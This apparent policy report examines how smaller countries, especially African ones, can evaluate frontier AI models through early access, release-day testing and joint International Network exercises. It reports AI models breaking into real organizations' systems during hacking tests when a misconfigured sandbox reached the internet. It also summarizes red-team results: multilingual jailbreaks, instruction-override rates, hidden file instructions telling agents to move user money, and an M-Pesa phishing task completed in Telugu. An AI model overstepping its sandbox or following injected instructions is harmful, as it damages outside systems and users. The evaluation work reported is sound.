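Europe's rules may also help indirectly, because a developer that has signed the code needs outside evaluators. A laboratory in Nairobi could offer to evaluate the developer's models in African languages. It would gain practice with unreleased models, although the developer would choose which laboratories to use.

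#### Bargaining with others

Chatham House sees two options for countries that don't lead in AI. They can align with the United States or China, offering energy, data or favorable treatment in return for access, or they can negotiate together. It prefers the second, and warned in June that alignment wouldn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Britain's loss of access in September fits that warning, but it regained access within weeks, which suggests that a close ally's complaints still have some influence.

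A bloc can offer developers customers who trust their products and some protection against a disaster that would disrupt everyone's business. The EU wasn't among the first to get access to Mythos, but it received an offer after talks. Fifty-five African governments acting together might likewise get one team of testers into a developer's program where Eswatini alone could not. They would have to agree on which team to send and how quickly it could warn them all. If Washington controlled the list, they would still need its approval. The International Network could be a starting point, but Chatham House notes that its members didn't design it for political action.

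#### Testing on the day of release

A country can test a model without anyone's permission on the day it goes on sale. To be ready, its testing unit should load its tests, get its budget approved and set up an account with a high rate limit before the model is announced.

With a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, 500 clinical questions at 2,000 tokens each would take about two minutes. The 30 runs of the hacking task would take 30 hours. By the second day, the unit would have made as many runs as the outside tester made in five days on a shared connection before release. Nurses would need longer to check the clinical answers, but a ministry can usually wait a week before it buys.

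The unit would still be testing a version with safeguards, and attackers would have the model too. Two days may be enough time for a central bank to warn other banks, but not for them to repair their software. Testing early is therefore most useful when a model can find serious flaws quickly.

This approach also fails for models that developers never sell to the public, such as Mythos Preview. A staged launch gives outsiders some warning. GPT-5.6 Sol was available only to approved customers for 12 days before the government cleared its wider release. Outsiders couldn't test the model then, but they knew it was coming, and a security agency could have used the time to finish overdue repairs.

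### Harm before release

Some testers think the debate over early access wrongly focuses on release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," according to Axios. A capable model with bad aims could do damage earlier, during training or in the developer's own tests. Apollo could gain work if developers tested earlier, but recent incidents support Hobbhahn's point.

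OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic released the model. Anthropic missed this case in its first search of about 141,000 records. It later searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

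An institute that received Opus 4.6 a week before its release could not have prevented the January break-in. It would have had to test the model during training, which developers are even less likely to allow than a test of a finished model. Asking for prompt incident reports is more practical for a small country. According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A foreign government could ask the United States to pass on reports that concern its hospitals and banks, and could also require developers to share such reports as a condition of its contracts with them.

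The objection is weaker where the danger comes from people misusing a model rather than from the model's own behavior. Before release, only the developer's staff and a limited group of outsiders can use the model in an attack. A bank in Accra already faces some risk during development, but many more people could use the model against it after release, including any criminal with an account who gets past the safeguards.

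## What joint testing lets a participant do alone

An institute that can't get access to an unreleased model can still test released ones together with other institutes. Members of the International Network have published three joint testing exercises, in which they divided the work of testing the same models. Each participant got results it would have struggled to produce by itself. Whether it could produce the next set of results alone depends on which part of the work it did.

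### The pilot and the language exercise

In a small pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to Adan and colleagues. The pilot's report mentions "input" from other members without naming them, and there is no record of an African institution helping to analyze the Yoruba and Swahili results.

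Singapore and Japan led the language exercise of early 2025, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts were designed to get two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, to help with crimes, reveal private information, violate copyright or ignore their instructions. Singapore ran all the tests on Moonshot, its free testing software, and wrote the guide for marking the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Each institute then marked the answers in its own languages.

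On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. In Japan's own runs, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

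Local markers also noticed faults in the test. Canada's Cantonese marker pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired.

Britain led a separate part of the exercise, on hacking. France supplied its own benchmark for that part, and Japan and South Korea translated test material.

### The agent exercise

In July 2025 the network turned to testing agents, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

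To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents worked with imitation tools, so they could not do any real damage.

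A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and a smaller open-weight one passed 23%. In Kiswahili they passed 51% and 20%. Each language had only 156 tasks and one run per model, so a score could be off by up to eight points either way, and small differences between languages may be due to chance.

The scores also depend on skill, not only safety. An agent failed a harmless task if it did the task badly, and it could pass a test containing hidden instructions because it wasn't capable enough to follow them. Canada's testers found that the open-weight model scored better on the leak tests in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at following an attacker's instructions in Farsi. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

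Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. In one, the agent is told to pose as customer service at Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and use a fake link to get a customer to reset the PIN for M-Pesa, a mobile money service. Both models refused in English but complied in Telugu, an Indian language. Kenya wrote the task from its knowledge of local fraud, and Canadian testers found the weakness because they could read Telugu, so neither country would have been likely to find it alone.

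In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens on the harder tasks added almost no successes, although newer models have since gained from much higher limits. The institutes learned more from reading the records of the runs, a job that Kenya, Canada and South Korea shared. They found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave a wrong file name, and a country that received only the scores would have attributed those failures to the model.

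### How often automated judges disagreed with people

In both exercises, people and automated judges marked the same answers. The table shows how often they disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable. The automated judges in July were a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one that officially supports only English. Most of the July ranges show the rates for fraud and for leaks, but the Telugu range combines the two.

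| Language | Who marked it in July | Early 2025 | July 2025, large judge | July 2025, small judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore | 5% or less | 12–20% | 16–34% |
| French | France | 8.3% | 10–20% | 14–34% |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 9–25% | 16–28% |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | 22% | 27% |
| Hindi | Singapore | – | 25–27% | 44–52% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less | 30–45% | 38–45% |
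| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | 34–52% | 45–65% |
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | – | – |

Judges and people disagreed much more in the second exercise than in the first, especially in Kiswahili. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots. For instance, some judges passed an agent that had started a crime and then stopped to ask a question, while people failed it. The marking process may also explain part of the rise, because people in the language exercise could see the judge's verdicts and may have been influenced by them. In July, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main marking sheet.

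Seah and colleagues name Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili as the languages with the most disagreement, but Australia's figures for Mandarin are higher and lie well outside the report's overall range of 15–41%. Australia may have counted answers that people couldn't classify, which the overall figures leave out. Until someone recalculates Australia's figures, testers should be as wary of automated judges in Mandarin as in Kiswahili.

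A judge can also miss many bad answers even when it rarely disagrees with people. Japan's institute compared the judge's marks with people's marks on 800 Japanese answers from the language exercise. The two disagreed about acceptability in only 59 cases, or 7%. But the judge had accepted all 59, and people had rejected only 111 answers in total, so the judge missed more than half of the bad ones. A ministry that relied on this judge would have thought the models misbehaved about half as often as they did.

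Judges were usually too lenient in July as well, but not always. On the English tasks where a hidden instruction was meant to steal private data, people passed one model 84% of the time, while the large judge passed it only 28% of the time. Applying one correction to the whole exercise would therefore make some results less accurate, so a tester needs human marks for each kind of task as well as each language.

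Other research finds better agreement on chatbots' answers. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual people marked 3,000 answers that GPT-4o had also judged, and the average kappa was 0.64. *IndicSafe* suggests that many disagreements were about borderline answers, but counting near misses as partial agreement raised kappa only to 0.67, so borderline answers probably explain only a small part of the disagreement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item for testers on whether people marked at least some of the answers in every language.

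### What the network has agreed since

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by October 2026. The network has spent the year writing guidance. In February its members set out eight points of agreement and five open questions, according to UK AISI. They agreed, for example, that testers should publish enough detail for others to repeat a test, and should check the quality of their results even when money is short. The open questions include what a tester with limited money should measure first and which information is too dangerous to publish.

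UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. France's institute published advice on the question about money. It recommends first working out which decision the test will inform, then starting with a light test and testing further only if that one finds something.

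The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), tells testers to check automated scores against human scores on a representative sample. But it leaves open whether using a version of a test that needs less computing power counts as good practice, a question that matters most to poor countries. It also leaves out safeguard tests and how to write new tests, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to agents. Most of Kenya's work in the joint exercises was in these three areas.

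### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In November 2026 Adan and colleagues examined whether taking part in a test gives people the means to test on their own. Their framework has four dimensions:

- **Power** is control over the test and over what it runs on.
- **Access** covers the terms on which a tester can use models and computers, and for how long.
- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.
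- **Independence** is whether the tester can choose what to test, run it, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

Power over testing can be divided into design authority (deciding what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (controlling the computing, data, money and access to models). A tester can contribute to a design without controlling it. For example, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, but Singapore supplied the guide for marking them.

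The researchers applied the framework to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025.

| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the language and agent exercises, two medical studies | None or minimal in the exercises, not assessed in the medical studies |
| Africans | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
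| Africans | None used | A critique of HealthBench, a review of AI in universities | Over their own analysis only |
| Africans | Partly Africans | InkubaLM | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |

The two projects with high independence used little computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu using about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost about $60 at the November 2026 rental price for an H100. SAfriSenti, a South African university project on the sentiment of tweets, used the universities' own machines and some paid cloud services.

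But both teams tested models they had trained or adapted themselves, while most governments need to test finished models from abroad. The African teams that tested closed models used the companies' own services, and the companies could end that access. Even Britain is not fully independent of the companies, as the weeks it lost in September showed.

For the International Network, the researchers made 29 records, one for each exercise that each institute could have joined. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise. In the table, "other work" means translating, marking or analyzing.

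| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Language and hacking exercise, early 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Other work | Absent |
| Japan | Not named | Led, ran models | Other work |
| Australia | Not named | Designed new parts, ran models | Designed new parts, ran models |
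| France | Not named | Designed new parts | Designed new parts, ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Other work | Designed new parts, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Other work | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Other work | Other work |
| Kenya | Not named | Other work | Designed new parts |

In these records, every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya moved from marking answers in the language exercise to writing tasks in the agent exercise, but the reports don't record it running a model in either. The institutes of France, South Korea and Australia designed new parts of the agent exercise without leading it, and all three ran models. Canada is far richer than Kenya and has no recorded runs either, so poverty alone can't explain who ran models.

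### How far the evidence goes

The link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so a team without control of its computing can't score high on independence. They acknowledge this, but say the cases also show that control over design alone never gave a team more than partial independence.

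That finding rests on few cases and on how the researchers coded them. Their stated rule counts free computing credits from a company as partial control. They applied it to InkubaLM, whose makers used Microsoft credits, but coded Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as having no control, although these also relied on credits. The difference may be fair, because those three tested closed models. But if the researchers had coded those three as partial control too, they would have had no project that ran models as evidence of what happens when Africans control only the design.

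The records of the joint exercises also lack detail. Seven of the 29 records concern members that the pilot's report doesn't name, so they don't show anyone's role. Elsewhere, "not documented" means only that nobody wrote it down. During the agent exercise, Canada's testers did run one small model, a safety filter, on the Farsi and Telugu prompts. It wasn't one of the agents under test, so the researchers could reasonably leave it out. But Canada's National Research Council has since studied automated judges for the Canadian institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), and that work probably required running the judges.

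Sources disagree about who led the agent exercise. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Japan as a leader, along with Britain and Singapore. Adan and colleagues list Japan as a contributor that ran no models. If the department is right, a country can lead an exercise without running any models.

Running models in a joint exercise doesn't prove that a country will be able to test them alone later. Japan ran its own tests in early 2025, but a year later its government judged that the country's AI safety institute couldn't carry out evaluations itself.

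Kenya and Canada may also have chosen their roles. Singapore had the software, and Canada had people who could read Farsi and Telugu. The documents can't show whether Kenya asked to run models and was turned down, or preferred to spend its time on the fraud work. The researchers plan to interview participants, which could answer this.

The claim that automated judges did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control is also doubtful. In the language exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, the language of one of the leaders. In July, the highest figures were for Mandarin, which Australia marked, and Australia ran models in both exercises.

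#### What Kenya could rerun now

Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya having a right to repeat the language exercise, but in practice it may not need that right. Vij and colleagues put the prompts and scoring measures on Moonshot for anyone to use, and both models are open-weight. Gemma 2 27B takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single H100, which rents for about $71 a day. One person marking 100 answers a day would need a week to mark up to 699 answers in Kiswahili, and that week's work would cost about $1,050 at the daily rate used earlier.

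Kenya could therefore repeat both its own half of the work and Singapore's for one of the two models. It would need little more than $1,100 and the time of an engineer who can set up the software, and having that engineer matters more here than having a data center.

### The case for dividing the work

A participant that never runs a model may still be using its money well. Kenya wrote ten tasks and got results on 156 tasks in Kiswahili, using tools that it mostly didn't have to build.

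Running the models was probably one of the cheapest parts. If an agent used 50,000 tokens per task, running two models on 156 tasks would take 15.6 million tokens and cost about $87 at the Opus price. Finding people who know both Kiswahili and mobile-money fraud is much harder than raising that sum, so it makes sense for Kenya to supply that knowledge and for Singapore to run the tests.

The arrangement works less well when a government needs to make a decision. The institutes named the two models in the language exercise but didn't say which one got which score, and they didn't name the agents. A Kenyan ministry choosing an AI assistant can learn that one product passed more than twice as many tasks in Kiswahili as another, but not which product did better. The secrecy is understandable, because the exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to rank products.

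The irregular timing of joint exercises is also a problem. The network published three in about eight months and then, as far as Adan and colleagues could find, none in the 15 months to October 2026. Developers released several generations of models during those 15 months, and a country that relied only on joint exercises would have had no new results on any of them.

A country that shares a test's design with others may still need to run the test alone, on the product it wants to buy and when it has to decide.

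### Terms that would pass the ability on

Adan and colleagues recommend that future exercises give each participant direct access to the models and computing, not just the leader's results. Tokens cost $87 a language, so their cost is no reason to refuse. The leader could still run the whole test once, while each participant repeated the part in its own language. This would train the participant's staff and might catch mistakes in the first run.

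They also want every participant to lead at least one strand, including its measures and scoring. Kenya, for example, could lead on mobile-money fraud. It would choose the tasks, decide what counts as a pass and check the automated judge's verdicts against those of Kiswahili speakers. Institutes with different scoring rules would find it harder to combine their results. But the network would lose little, because Seah and colleagues already found a single pass rate hard to interpret when the tasks were so different.

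Participants should also be free to rerun the test and publish their own results. To do that, they need to keep the tasks, the tools and, most usefully, the answers that people have marked. With those answers, Kenya could check a new automated judge in an afternoon without paying anyone to mark them again. The network would have to make exceptions for dangerous material. UK AISI notes that Canada's institute recommends withholding sensitive data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, but a fake Safaricom message would not fall into those categories.

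None of this will last unless funding continues after the exercise ends. All 12 African projects depended on grants, credits or other support with an end date. IrokoBench had five short-term sources of support, each requiring a separate application. Employing two testers at $36,000 a year each and spending $10,000 a year on tokens and marking would cost $246,000 over three years, a modest sum for a development bank or one of the richer members.

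The funder could make the later payments depend on a simple check. Within three months of the exercise, the participant would run its own strand on a newly released model without help, and the leader would repeat a sample of the runs. If the two sets of results didn't match, or the participant couldn't run the test, the funder would find out while there was still money left to fix the problem.
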